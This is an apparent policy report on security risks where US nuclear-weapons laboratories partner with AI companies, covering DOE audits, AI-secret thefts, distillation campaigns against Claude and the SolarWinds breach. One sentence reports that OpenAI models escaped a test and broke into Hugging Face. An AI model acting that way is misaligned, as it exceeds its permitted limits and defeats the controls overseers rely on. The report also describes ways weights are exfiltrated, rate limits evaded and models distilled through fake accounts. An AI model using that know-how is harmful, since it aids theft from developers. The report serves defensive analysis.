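According to ExecutiveBiz, the intruders reached only the plant's office systems, not the machinery that makes weapon parts. Specialists thought the machinery was probably on an isolated network, but they were inferring this from normal practice at such plants. Jen Sovada, an executive at the security firm Claroty, warned that an intruder who crossed into that network could affect the controllers that run robots and precision assembly equipment.

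The office systems could hold information valuable to a rival. Eberly points out that unclassified manufacturing documents can contain design tolerances, the amounts by which a part may acceptably differ from its drawing. A rival could use these to estimate how precise and reliable American weapons are. Assembly procedures would help with the same estimates and could also show which supplier is hardest to replace.

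### Whether the cloud limited the damage

The department credited its light losses partly to its "widespread use of the Microsoft M365 cloud". SharePoint Online did not have the flaws, so a site that had moved its documents there had no vulnerable server. If the department had kept everything on its own machines, it would have had many more servers exposed in the days before Microsoft released a fix.

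In this case, sites that relied more heavily on an outside company were safer. This is a good counterexample to the simplest version of Wentz's claim that each new partner or cloud connection gives intruders another way in.

However, the department has not said how many on-premises servers it had or how many the hackers entered. If, for example, they entered nine of ten, the total was small mainly because of the cloud, but if they entered nine of several hundred, other defenses or luck must have mattered more.

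Cloud services have also been breached. In 2023 a Chinese group used a stolen Microsoft key to forge logins to the company's cloud email and read messages at the State and Commerce departments. The departments could not have prevented this by maintaining their own servers well, because the key belonged to Microsoft. The Air Force's Cloud One breach did not affect classified or mission-critical systems, according to the Associated Press, but the National Security Council was involved in the investigation.

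A cloud customer also has to trust the people who maintain the cloud. ProPublica found that for a decade Microsoft had used foreign engineers, including some in China, to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. American "digital escorts" supervised the engineers but often lacked the expertise to judge their work. Microsoft's China-based engineers also maintained cloud systems for parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments. After ProPublica's reporting, the company stopped using them for the Defense Department.

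A team in China also maintained the on-premises version of SharePoint, so staying out of the cloud would not have avoided the problem. Microsoft said that an engineer in the United States supervised the team, that managers reviewed its code, and that the company was moving the work elsewhere. ProPublica did not find that the team had any role in the attacks. An engineer who maintains a cloud service may work on the system that holds the customer's data, whereas one who repairs on-premises software writes code that the customer later installs.

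The SharePoint case is only partly relevant to AI companies. Moving documents to Microsoft's cloud replaces a server the site would otherwise have to protect itself, whereas an AI partnership usually adds something new, such as a chatbot account or a shared data store, and leaves the old servers running. The department's experience suggests that replacing a poorly maintained system with a well-run outside service can make a site safer, but it does not show that adding a new outside service is harmless. An AI partnership is more comparable when it replaces something worse, such as scientists' use of personal chatbot accounts.

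The attacks reached hundreds of companies and government agencies, so the NNSA was not necessarily a special target. Canceling every AI partnership would not have fixed any of the vulnerabilities the hackers used. For these sites, finding and updating old servers may be a better use of additional security money than vetting another AI company.

### What the inspectors found on unclassified networks

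The Energy Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, tests the security of the department's unclassified systems every year. The tests for fiscal year 2024 ended before the SharePoint attacks, but the results came out four weeks after the attacks, on August 14, 2025. The inspector general's report, *The Department of Energy’s Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2025), covered 29 locations, some of them under the NNSA. The department began the year with 63 unresolved recommendations and closed 19. The inspectors made 79 new ones, and the department closed three of those, leaving 120 open at the end of the year, nearly twice as many as at the start.

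That increase could reflect more thorough inspections rather than worse security. Individual test results are more informative. Nine locations had many machines that were missing updates or running software its maker no longer supported. At one of them, unsupported software left 58 of the 62 workstations tested with serious flaws.

At another location, inspectors in 2023 found more than 510 flaws from missing updates on 10 of 15 servers. When they returned a year later, they found 660 on 17 of 18. The average per affected server fell from about 51 to 39, so staff had probably installed some updates. But the share of servers with such flaws rose from 67 to 94 percent, and an attacker often needs only one flaw on one server.

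Some of the causes were mundane. At two sites, software that was supposed to install updates automatically did not. At another location, two organizations each thought the other was responsible for fixing flaws, so nobody updated the workstations. Three sites asked the inspectors not to retest old problems because they had not finished fixing them.

The inspectors also found good practice. Four of the six sites they examined in more depth had accurate lists of their information systems, and one earned the top rating for using its security design to manage risk. The same department can include a laboratory with a strong security team and a neglected field office, so an average would not describe either one accurately.

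The inspectors withheld the names of the sites for security reasons, so the location with 660 flaws could be a weapons plant or a civilian office. The tests also did not cover classified systems. The results therefore cannot show that Los Alamos or Livermore neglects its servers.

They do raise a doubt about Wentz's prediction that intruders will turn to the laboratories' partners as the laboratories harden their own systems. A large AI company may be better at updating its servers than some of the department's sites are, in which case a sensible intruder would start with the site. If a scientist there had saved an API key for an AI service on an unpatched workstation, a thief who copied the key could use the scientist's account and, depending on the service, might be able to read stored files or earlier conversations. The site's weaknesses would then expose the AI company, the reverse of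 what Wentz describes.

The next year's review found similar problems. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses Identified With the Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2026), issued in March, reported 33 findings, 13 of them repeated from earlier years. The inspectors made 73 recommendations, and managers at two locations rejected nine of them. The audit of the department's accounts also found a significant weakness in how it controlled access to its financial systems, partly because managers had not noticed that some people had access they did not need.

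The total of 73 is lower than the year before, but the two documents use different counting methods, and the department does not make the status of individual findings public. The 13 repeats are easier to interpret because the department had known about those weaknesses for at least a year.

### Incomplete inventories and unchecked suppliers

When Microsoft published its warning on July 19, each SharePoint customer first had to find out which of its servers ran the software. A separate audit suggests that the Energy Department would have struggled to do this quickly for some programs. DOE Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed to Address the Department of Energy’s Exposure to Information Technology* (DOE-OIG-26-09, 2026) found that the department lacked an accurate inventory of its critical software. The auditors warned that the department might therefore be unable to respond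 rapidly if someone compromised a program it relied on.

The department also did not always assess the risk before it bought technology, even when the seller was under foreign ownership, control or influence. The auditors wrote that an assessment might have led a site to monitor a supplier more closely, review it regularly or choose a different one. They acknowledged that the department had made progress, and suggested that it keep a correct inventory and put proper procedures in place for checking purchases at three of the sites they had reviewed.

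The audit ran from September 2022 to March 2025. It ended before o3 arrived at Los Alamos, Livermore gave all its staff access to Claude, or the Genesis Mission began, so it does not show how the department vetted those companies. But the same weaknesses would cause problems when laboratories use AI. A frontier model comes with code from many sources, and a site that cannot list its critical software would struggle to list the programs that contain a particular model.

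An audit by the accounting firm KPMG found related problems at the department level. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy’s Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026), the department had no complete inventory of its information systems, had not fully carried out a data strategy or a program to monitor risks, and had some out-of-date contracts and policies. The department accepted all 11 of KPMG's recommendations.

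Outdated contracts are a bigger problem at the Energy Department than at most agencies because companies run nearly all of its laboratories and plants. A new federal security rule often applies to the people who manage a laboratory's servers only when the department writes it into the operating contract, and it applies to an AI supplier only if the contractor passes it on. A laboratory with a contract several years old may be following rules written before its staff used chatbots.

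The department's rules for AI were also incomplete. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2025) ranked cybersecurity among the department's highest risks and called for a comprehensive framework to govern AI. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported in December 2025 that the department lacked such a framework for both AI and cybersecurity. The same month, the department announced agreements with 24 companies and other organizations for the Genesis Mission.

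The NNSA's chief information officer, James Wolff, puts part of the responsibility on suppliers, saying that "industry has not done enough" on security (Wilkinson, 2026, *Nuclear agency's top IT official*). Microsoft's first attempt to fix the SharePoint flaws failed, which supports his view. Wolff also plans to use AI to help check suppliers. A model could compare thousands of them against ownership records and lists of known flaws, work that the auditors found people were not always doing. It would help less if a supplier had hidden its ownership or the department did not know what it had bought.

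### Classified information on the wrong computers

The inspectors' tests of unclassified systems would not normally reveal whether employees handle classified information correctly, which is the subject of two recent enforcement cases. On September 10, 2025, the department told Mission Support and Test Services, the contractor for the NNSA's Nevada sites, that it would investigate the processing of classified information on unapproved computer systems. According to DOE Office of Enterprise Assessments' *Notice of Intent to Investigate, Mission Support and Test Services, LLC* (2025), the processing took place at the Special Technologies Laboratory in Santa Barbara, California, which is part of the Nevada sites.

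The second case is at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons. The DOE Office of Enterprise Assessments' *Notice of Intent to Investigate, PanTeXas Deterrence, LLC* (2026) describes a July 29 notice to the plant's contractor about the "improper protection of a classified desktop computer". Both notices open investigations into possible violations but do not establish that either company broke the rules. Neither mentions hackers, lost information or AI.

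An unapproved system could be a locked-away, offline computer whose security approval had expired, or it could be an ordinary office laptop. An intruder would not have to cross the air gap to reach a secret on the laptop, because someone would already have moved the secret off the isolated network.

Chatbots make this kind of mistake easier. An engineer who pastes a classified paragraph into a tool approved only for unclassified work, perhaps to fix the grammar, has processed classified information on an unapproved system. The laboratory and its supplier may then have the text in their logs, and security staff have to find and delete every copy. A classified model such as the one on Venado reduces the temptation for people who have an account.

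### Fewer federal staff to check the contractors

The NNSA's federal staff oversees about 70,000 contractor employees in the nuclear-weapons complex. That staff peaked at 1,991 early in fiscal year 2025 and then fell by 236, or 11.9 percent, by the second quarter of fiscal year 2026, according to *National Nuclear Security Administration*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Most of those who left retired or resigned, and the agency hired very few replacements. If the number of contractor employees stayed the same, the ratio of contractor employees to federal employees rose from about 35 to about 40.

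The Energy Department as a whole lost more than 3,500 of its 15,705 federal employees in 2025, over 20 percent, so the NNSA lost a smaller share of its staff than the rest of the department. But the NNSA's workload was growing, and GAO says it is the agency's largest since the Cold War, as it manages a $200 billion program to modernize weapons and facilities.

GAO's summary does not give the number of cybersecurity staff who left, so the report is not direct evidence that the networks are less secure. It does list contract specialists among the occupations that lost staff. These specialists help put security requirements into the operating contracts, some of which KPMG had found to be out of date. Newhouse (2026), in *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions*, reported that GAO also found staff losses had reduced oversight of how sites protect nuclear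 material.

The department has also changed the rules that its remaining staff enforce. On August 13, 2026, it announced Project Velocity, which revised 46 of the directives governing its laboratories, production plants and other sites, and canceled four. The department said it wanted to judge contractors by their performance rather than by whether they followed each procedure. In a November 20 letter, two senior Democrats, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, asked the inspector general to investigate (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

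Murray and Kaptur objected to weaker safety protections, the end of standard reporting of accidents and injuries, and the loss of formal ways to settle disputes. They also asked whether contractors had helped write the changes. Their letter was mainly about safety, oversight and cost and named no rule on cybersecurity or classified information, so it is not evidence of whether Project Velocity loosened any such rule.

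The rule behind the Santa Barbara and Pantex investigations is a federal regulation, which the department cannot cancel by revising a directive. But the regulation also enforces detailed requirements that appear in directives, so changing the directives could narrow what investigators can pursue.

Even if every security rule stayed the same, Project Velocity could affect security by giving contractors more discretion and federal officials less time for reviews. Judging contractors by performance works best when poor performance is visible, as when a part fails inspection or a building is late. A site with 17 unpatched servers can do its work well for years, and its weak security can go unnoticed until someone breaks in or an inspector runs a scan.

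## Theft of secrets from AI companies

A thief who wants an American AI model does not need to go through a weapons laboratory, because the company that trained the model keeps the original. The company also holds other information a spy might want, such as its training methods and its customers' questions. A thief can also copy some of a model's ability without breaking in.

### What there is to steal

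| What a thief takes | How | Effect of a laboratory partnership on its value |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | An intrusion or an insider | Small, unless the company trained the model on laboratory data |
| Training methods and data-center designs | An intrusion, an insider, or an employee who talks | Almost none |
| Training data | An intrusion or an insider | Large if it includes unpublished laboratory data |
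| Customers' conversations and files | An intrusion at the company, its cloud provider or a reseller, or a stolen customer login | Large, because weapons-laboratory staff become customers |
| Ability, copied by distillation | Customer accounts, often under false names | Small, unless laboratory data has improved the model |

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. The copy is imperfect, but the copier never has to enter the company's network.

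Stolen weights are useful immediately, but models become outdated, as o3 did in little more than a year. Training methods stay useful longer because a rival who learns how a company built one model can apply that knowledge to the next, given enough chips. Methods are also much harder to protect, since a researcher can explain an important idea on one page or over dinner.

Among the secrets an AI company holds, customers' conversations are the most affected by a partnership with a weapons laboratory. Before Livermore gave its staff Claude, a thief who copied Anthropic's logs might have found a few questions from weapons engineers using personal accounts. An official deployment could add millions of questions a year, labeled with the laboratory's name. Laboratory data used to train models could matter as much, but no public evidence shows that weapon data has gone to an AI company for training.

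### The 2023 breach of OpenAI

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology, according to two unnamed people quoted in The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times report. They said the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The hacker therefore obtained training methods, or at least discussion of them, but not model weights.

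Executives told the staff about the breach in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI. In their view the breach did not endanger national security, since they took the hacker for someone acting alone and knew of no link to another country's government. They may have been right, but by not telling law enforcement they gave up the best chance to have that belief independently checked.

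CSIS says OpenAI "has reported" breaches like the one in 2023, but the public learned of that breach more than a year later, and only because insiders spoke to a newspaper. Other companies may also have chosen not to disclose breaches, so the known thefts may be an incomplete sample.

After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a manager at OpenAI, sent its board a memo saying the company was not doing enough to keep out China and other foreign adversaries. OpenAI later fired him. The company said that he had leaked information, that the memo had nothing to do with his dismissal, and that it disagreed with many of his later claims. Aschenbrenner said he was fired for political reasons. The breach gives his warning some support, because if a lone hacker could read researchers' discussions, a state intelligence service with more people and time probably could have too.

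### The case of Linwei Ding

Ding, a software engineer at Google, already had access to the material he stole. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. According to the 2024 indictment, he pasted text from company files into a notes program on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded the PDFs, which helped him avoid detection.

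The stolen pages explained how Google builds its AI supercomputers, covering its custom chips, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. The department's list of stolen secrets contains no model weights. Meanwhile, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Zhisuan. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

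In January 2026 a jury convicted former Google engineer Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. On August 20 Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him on all seven espionage counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as finding no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains that the theft convictions stand because theft of trade secrets does not require a foreign state's involvement.

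On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay about $189,000 in restitution. He also fined Ding $25,000 according to *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026), or $2,500 according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Ding was appealing his conviction in October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

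That month the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese entities, most of them connected to the investment firm MiraclePlus, under a law against significant theft of trade secrets. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) says the law covers those who engage in such theft or benefit from it. Neither the law nor the surviving criminal charges require showing that Ding worked for Beijing.

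The Ding case is good evidence that an insider can remove valuable AI secrets over many months, but poor evidence of Chinese state spying, although officials often present it as such. Prosecutors had Ding's files, his presentations to investors and his application to a government talent program in Shanghai, and the judge still found that they had not proved he meant to help the Chinese government. Investigators usually have far less evidence of motive when an anonymous intruder breaks into a server.

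### Copying a model through its answers

A developer distills a rival's model by sending it large numbers of prompts, saving the answers and training its own model to produce similar ones. The rival's model can also score the weaker model's attempts, so that training rewards the better ones. AI companies routinely distill their own models into cheaper versions. But Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and its terms forbid competitors from training on Claude's answers, so a Chinese developer that wants to distill Claude has to hide its identity.

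In February 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of running such campaigns through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets | Anthropic's evidence for who did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers to sensitive questions | Details attached to the requests led to specific researchers |
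| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request details matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of software tools | Request details, and timing that fitted the company's product plans |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for only about 1 percent of the exchanges. Anthropic got its clearest view of a campaign in progress from MiniMax, which redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

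The accounts came largely from proxy services, which resell access to American models. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' prompts with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it.

A later campaign shows why individual accounts are hard to spot. In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities through more than 28.8 million exchanges on almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). That averages about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day, which a busy programmer could easily send, so the campaign is detectable only from the pattern across accounts.

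By September Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese developers of distilling Claude. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a short summary on a news aggregator, attributes 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation. It also says the distillers used stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys, passed their own customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and bought transcripts of other people's conversations from resellers.

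Other American companies reported similar activity. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and Google documented attempts against its Gemini models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo blaming mostly China-based actors. In a September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six Chinese firms and judged that the Chinese government was likely aware of their activity. The agencies did not say in the advisory's summary that Beijing had ordered the campaigns.

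It is fairly well established that Chinese developers distilled American models on a large scale. Several companies and agencies describe the same methods, although the agencies probably relied partly on the companies' data. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it competes with the firms it accuses and supports limits on chip exports to China, which it argues are more justified because of distillation. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, describes the accusations as part of a new round of American technology controls.

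The size of the distillers' gain is much less certain. A joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) released in November finds that much of China's apparent AI progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how important distillation is to China's AI industry. A count of exchanges can't show how much the accused firms gained, because they also do their own research, and outsiders can't tell how good their models would have been without Claude's answers.

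For nuclear information, distillation is among the less worrying kinds of theft. Even someone with a thousand false accounts sees only the answers to their own questions, not what other customers wrote. They also learn little from questions that Claude refuses, so a model's nuclear safeguards give some protection against distillation that they don't give once the weights are stolen. The trade in transcripts is an exception, because it can expose other customers' conversations. Martindale (2026) writes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that direct distillation may be fairly simple to stop, but that buying third-party conversations "remains an elusive vector". If an engineer at a weapons supplier used a cheap reseller to reach Claude, the reseller could keep the engineer's questions and sell them. No public report describes such a case.

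### The July 2026 testimony

On July 21, 2026, several former officials told the House Intelligence Committee about foreign spying on AI companies. AI was one of several subjects at the hearing, which the committee's *Crawford Announces Open Full Committee Hearing* (2026) advertised as a session on new threats 25 years after the September 11 attacks.

Frank Cilluffo, a homeland-security official under President George W. Bush, said that anyone now working for the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, would be "looking at frontier model companies" (Defense One, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026). H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser to President Trump, said that American counterintelligence had fallen behind, partly because counterterrorism had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place spies in American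 firms.

Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said that spies now targeted many more private companies and that AI would change how investigators detect human spies. Seth Jones, who heads the defense department at CSIS, where Wentz worked, said that many states were poorly equipped to track Chinese espionage.

In the remarks that Defense One quotes, no witness names an AI company that spies had entered or a secret they had taken. Cilluffo argued from motive, and his argument is good because stolen research would save China years of work. The witnesses may know of cases they could not discuss in an open hearing, but the public learned from them only that experts expect such spying, not that it had succeeded.

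David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, gave the same committee more detail in separate testimony. His *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age* divides the threats to frontier developers into hacking, insiders and distillation. Feith's example of an insider is Ding, and for distillation he cites the White House memo. He gives no example of hackers breaking into a frontier developer, though hacking would be the most likely way for a foreign service to steal weights from abroad.

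Gladstone AI, a private firm that has worked with the government on AI companies' weaknesses, made the stronger claim that China's Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier developer, according to The Washington Times (2025). It based this on interviews with the developers' researchers and executives, intelligence officers, hackers and others. Interviews are a weak basis for a claim about every company, though these people may well have seen evidence that the public has not. Outsiders cannot check the claim without at least one named incident.

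Several security failures involving AI companies have become public since 2023. In November 2025, OpenAI said that an intruder at Mixpanel, which analyzed traffic to OpenAI's website for developers, had taken customers' names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no conversations or keys. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #71* noted that Anthropic leaked the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, in 2026. In July 2026, OpenAI's own models escaped from a test and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). None of these incidents is a known case of a foreign state stealing frontier weights.

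### Security levels and who assigns them

The five-level scale that AI security specialists use comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by RAND, an American research organization. The study identified 38 ways to attack a model's weights and defined each security level by the kind of attacker that level should probably stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough upper limit of the attacker's effort |
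|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal gang, or an insider | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | The routine operations of a leading intelligence service | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

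A company at level 4 should keep out most Chinese operations, but probably not one that Beijing makes a top priority. RAND thought that no company could then reach level 5, the highest, and that doing so would probably require help from the national-security agencies.

The scale rates only how well a company protects its model weights. A company at level 5 could still lose its training methods through a conversation, or its model's abilities to people who train their own models on its outputs. The documented thefts do not show what level any company has reached, because none of those described here involved weights. The 2023 hacker may have been the kind of attacker that level 1 or 2 should stop, but did not reach OpenAI's weights. Ding was an insider, a threat that level 3 is meant to address, but took designs for the machines rather than weights.

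Companies' own statements are hard to match to RAND's security levels. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections, under an internal standard called ASL-3, for a model that it thought might help someone make biological or chemical weapons. The standard aims to stop criminal groups and most other attackers without state backing. It does not cover state programs that target Anthropic specifically, including those that recruit its employees, so it is closest to RAND's level 3. Google's framework, as revised in 2025, uses RAND's levels directly. It recommends a level for each dangerous ability that a model might acquire, but these recommendations do not show what protection Google has achieved.

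Both policies predate the much stronger models of 2026, which are more tempting to steal and better at finding flaws in the networks that protect them. Defenses that were adequate in 2025 could therefore have become inadequate.

Outside judgments have not filled the gap. The forum post's rating of most companies at level 2 or 3 is an estimate that was not based on an inspection. It is consistent with Gladstone's conclusion, since a company at level 3 would not be expected to keep out Chinese intelligence. A more reliable rating would require assessors to attempt a theft with the company's permission and publish at least the result.

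### Slowing down a theft

The large size of model weights helps defenders because it makes them slower to copy out. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections include limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A model with about 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte. At 100 megabits a second, for example, sending it would take about 22 hours.

The table compares this with two smaller thefts. It assumes that Livermore's staff send 5 million prompts a year, that each prompt is 2 kilobytes, and that a page of text is 3 kilobytes.

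| Speed limit | One terabyte of weights | A year of Livermore's prompts (10 gigabytes) | 2,000 pages of text (6 megabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 8 seconds | Under a second |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 13 minutes | Half a second |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 22 hours | 48 seconds |

At the lowest speed, an intruder has to stay hidden for 93 days, and defenders can stop the transfer if they notice it before it finishes. The intruder can shorten the transfer by storing each parameter less precisely. Using half a byte per parameter instead of two reduces the time to about 23 days but lowers the quality of the stolen model.

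A company that serves millions of people can't limit its whole data center's outgoing traffic to 1 megabit a second. If a chatbot sends each reader about 200 bytes of text a second, that limit would allow only about 600 readers at once. A million simultaneous readers would need 1.6 gigabits a second, and at that speed an intruder could copy out a terabyte in under an hour and a half. The company therefore has to set a separate limit for each group of machines that holds a copy of the weights. It also has to monitor the total, because an intruder who controlled 100 such groups, each limited to 1 megabit a second, could take a different hundredth of the model from each and finish in 22 hours.

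A limit on transfer speed does not stop an employee from walking out with a drive, and an intruder who captures the control plane may be able to remove the limit. Speed limits also give almost no protection to small amounts of data. Under the strictest limit in the table, everything Ding took would have transferred in about a minute, and a year of Livermore's questions would have taken less than a day. The measure that best protects a company's weights therefore does little to protect the information that a laboratory has most reason to worry about.

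### Whether the thief would find anything nuclear

Writing for CSIS, Wentz argues that an intrusion into laboratory systems aimed at commercial AI secrets "could also yield intelligence about nuclear-adjacent capabilities". The same might happen at the companies, but no public case shows a thief obtaining nuclear-adjacent information from an AI developer. The hacker who broke into OpenAI in 2023 took nothing about partners, and the breach came two years before the company's agreement with Los Alamos on nuclear work. Ding took the designs of Google's computers.

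The argument therefore depends on what the companies hold. Their announcements, and the normal business of supplying software, suggest several kinds of material:

- **Questions and files from laboratory staff.** These are the most valuable, but a thief would find them at the company only if it or its cloud provider hosts the model and keeps the text. The questions that scientists ask o3 on Venado stay at the laboratories.
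- **Questions from suppliers' staff.** Someone at a firm that makes seals or valves for Kansas City may have an ordinary subscription that no laboratory monitors. A thief could have a language model pick these conversations out of millions of others by their part numbers and customers' names.
- **Account records.** A list of names, email addresses and hours of use would show which employees rely on the tool. It would also help a spy write a convincing fake message about their accounts. The Mixpanel intruder took records of this kind, though nobody has said that they included a weapons laboratory.
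- **Installation and support records.** To maintain a model on a classified machine, engineers need to know its software versions and past faults, and the company needs to know which of its staff have clearances. An attacker who wanted to tamper with the next update would find all of this useful.
- **Safety material.** Anthropic holds the NNSA's list of nuclear risk indicators, whose value to a thief depends on how much the agency was willing to reveal.

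Some of this is speculative, because the companies may keep government work on separate systems, delete customers' text quickly, or leave the support records at the laboratory. A thief who targeted the weights might see none of this material, since a company has no reason to store its customers' questions in the same place. Wentz's claim is therefore plausible for a break-in to an AI company's customer systems, but much less so for one to its research systems.

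Stealing an AI company's technical secrets can also expose its nuclear work, because employees may discuss both in the same place. In 2023, a hacker found technical secrets by reading a staff forum at OpenAI, where employees described their work. OpenAI had not announced any nuclear work at the time. If engineers now used such a forum to solve a problem with the installation at Los Alamos, someone who broke in to steal training methods would also get that discussion, and might not realize its value until later.

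## The SolarWinds intrusion and the risk of escalation

A thief looking for AI secrets may come across nuclear information without recognizing its value. The people who discover the break-in probably would recognize it, and Wentz expects them to react much more strongly than they would to ordinary theft. Russian intelligence got into the NNSA's networks in 2020, and the response provides some record of how Washington reacts to spies in the nuclear-weapons complex.

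### Russian spies at the NNSA

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, a program that organizations use to monitor their networks. Hackers broke into the company as early as January 2019, according to GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022). They later hid a backdoor, a program that can give an intruder remote access, in a genuine version of Orion, which customers then installed. From early 2020 the hackers used the backdoor, among other techniques, against government agencies and companies. They got into nine federal agencies, according to FedScoop's *Federal agencies struggled to share information in SolarWinds aftermath, GAO finds*. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) first warned the rest of the government in December 2020.

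The backdoor is a real case of the tampering at a supplier that a laboratory risks when it imports an AI model.

*U.S. nuclear weapons agency hacked by suspected Russians* (Turton, Riley and Jacobs, December 17, 2020) cited a person who said the hack had affected unclassified systems at the Energy Department and the NNSA. Politico, which broke the story, reported suspicious activity on networks at Los Alamos, Sandia and the NNSA office that moves nuclear weapons by road.

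Shaylyn Hynes, the Department of Energy's spokeswoman, said that the malware was only on business networks. In the department's *DOE Update on Cyber Incident Related to Solar Winds Compromise* (2020), she added that it had not affected "mission essential national security functions", including the NNSA's. The Hill's *Energy Dept., nuclear agency breached as part of massive cyberattack* reported that Hynes had confirmed a breach of the NNSA's business networks, while DW, the German broadcaster, reported that she had denied any effect on the NNSA. The Hill's version is probably closer, since Hynes denied harm to the weapons work but did not deny that the agency's office computers had the malware. The department also said that the hackers had not compromised the NNSA's classified systems, according to Aviation Week's *Cyberattack Did Not Penetrate NNSA Classified Networks, DOE Says*.

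These assurances came within days of CISA's warning, while the investigation was still under way. GAO later found that six agencies had kept too few records to tell what had happened on their networks, and that the hackers might still have undetected access (House Oversight Committee Democrats, 2022). The Energy Department may not have been one of the six, but early statements about what spies did not take deserve some caution.

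The United States responded publicly on April 15, 2021, four months after the intrusion was discovered. The White House's *Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021) blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, and stated that U.S. intelligence agencies had "high confidence" in that attribution. The Treasury sanctioned six Russian technology companies that supported the intelligence services' hacking. It also barred American banks from buying new Russian government bonds directly from the issuer. The United States expelled ten people from Russia's diplomatic mission in Washington.

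The same package also punished Russia for interfering in the 2020 election and occupying Crimea, so it is hard to say how much of it was for SolarWinds. The White House did not mention the NNSA or nuclear weapons. The United States may also have responded secretly, but its public response was a fairly ordinary punishment for a large spying operation.

The SolarWinds intrusion reached the NNSA but led to no known military response. This is evidence against Wentz's claim that a connection with nuclear weapons would sharply change the response. The 2025 SharePoint intrusion, which also reached the NNSA, led to no known military response either.

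However, it was easy to tell that neither case was an attack on the deterrent. The Russian backdoor gave the SVR access to more than 16,000 computer systems around the world, so the NNSA was one victim among thousands. An intruder found only at Los Alamos would be more alarming. The United States was also not in a military confrontation with Russia, although it demanded in the April announcement that Moscow end its buildup on Ukraine's borders.

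### From theft to retaliation

For a theft of AI secrets to cause a wider conflict, several things have to happen in turn:

1. A foreign service breaks into a partnership's computers to steal model weights or training methods.
2. Those computers also hold nuclear work, or the stolen account gives access to both.
3. Defenders detect the intruder.
4. American officials conclude that the intruder is preparing an attack on the nuclear deterrent.
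5. They respond more strongly than they would to theft, and the foreign government, which thinks it only stole some software, treats the response as unprovoked.

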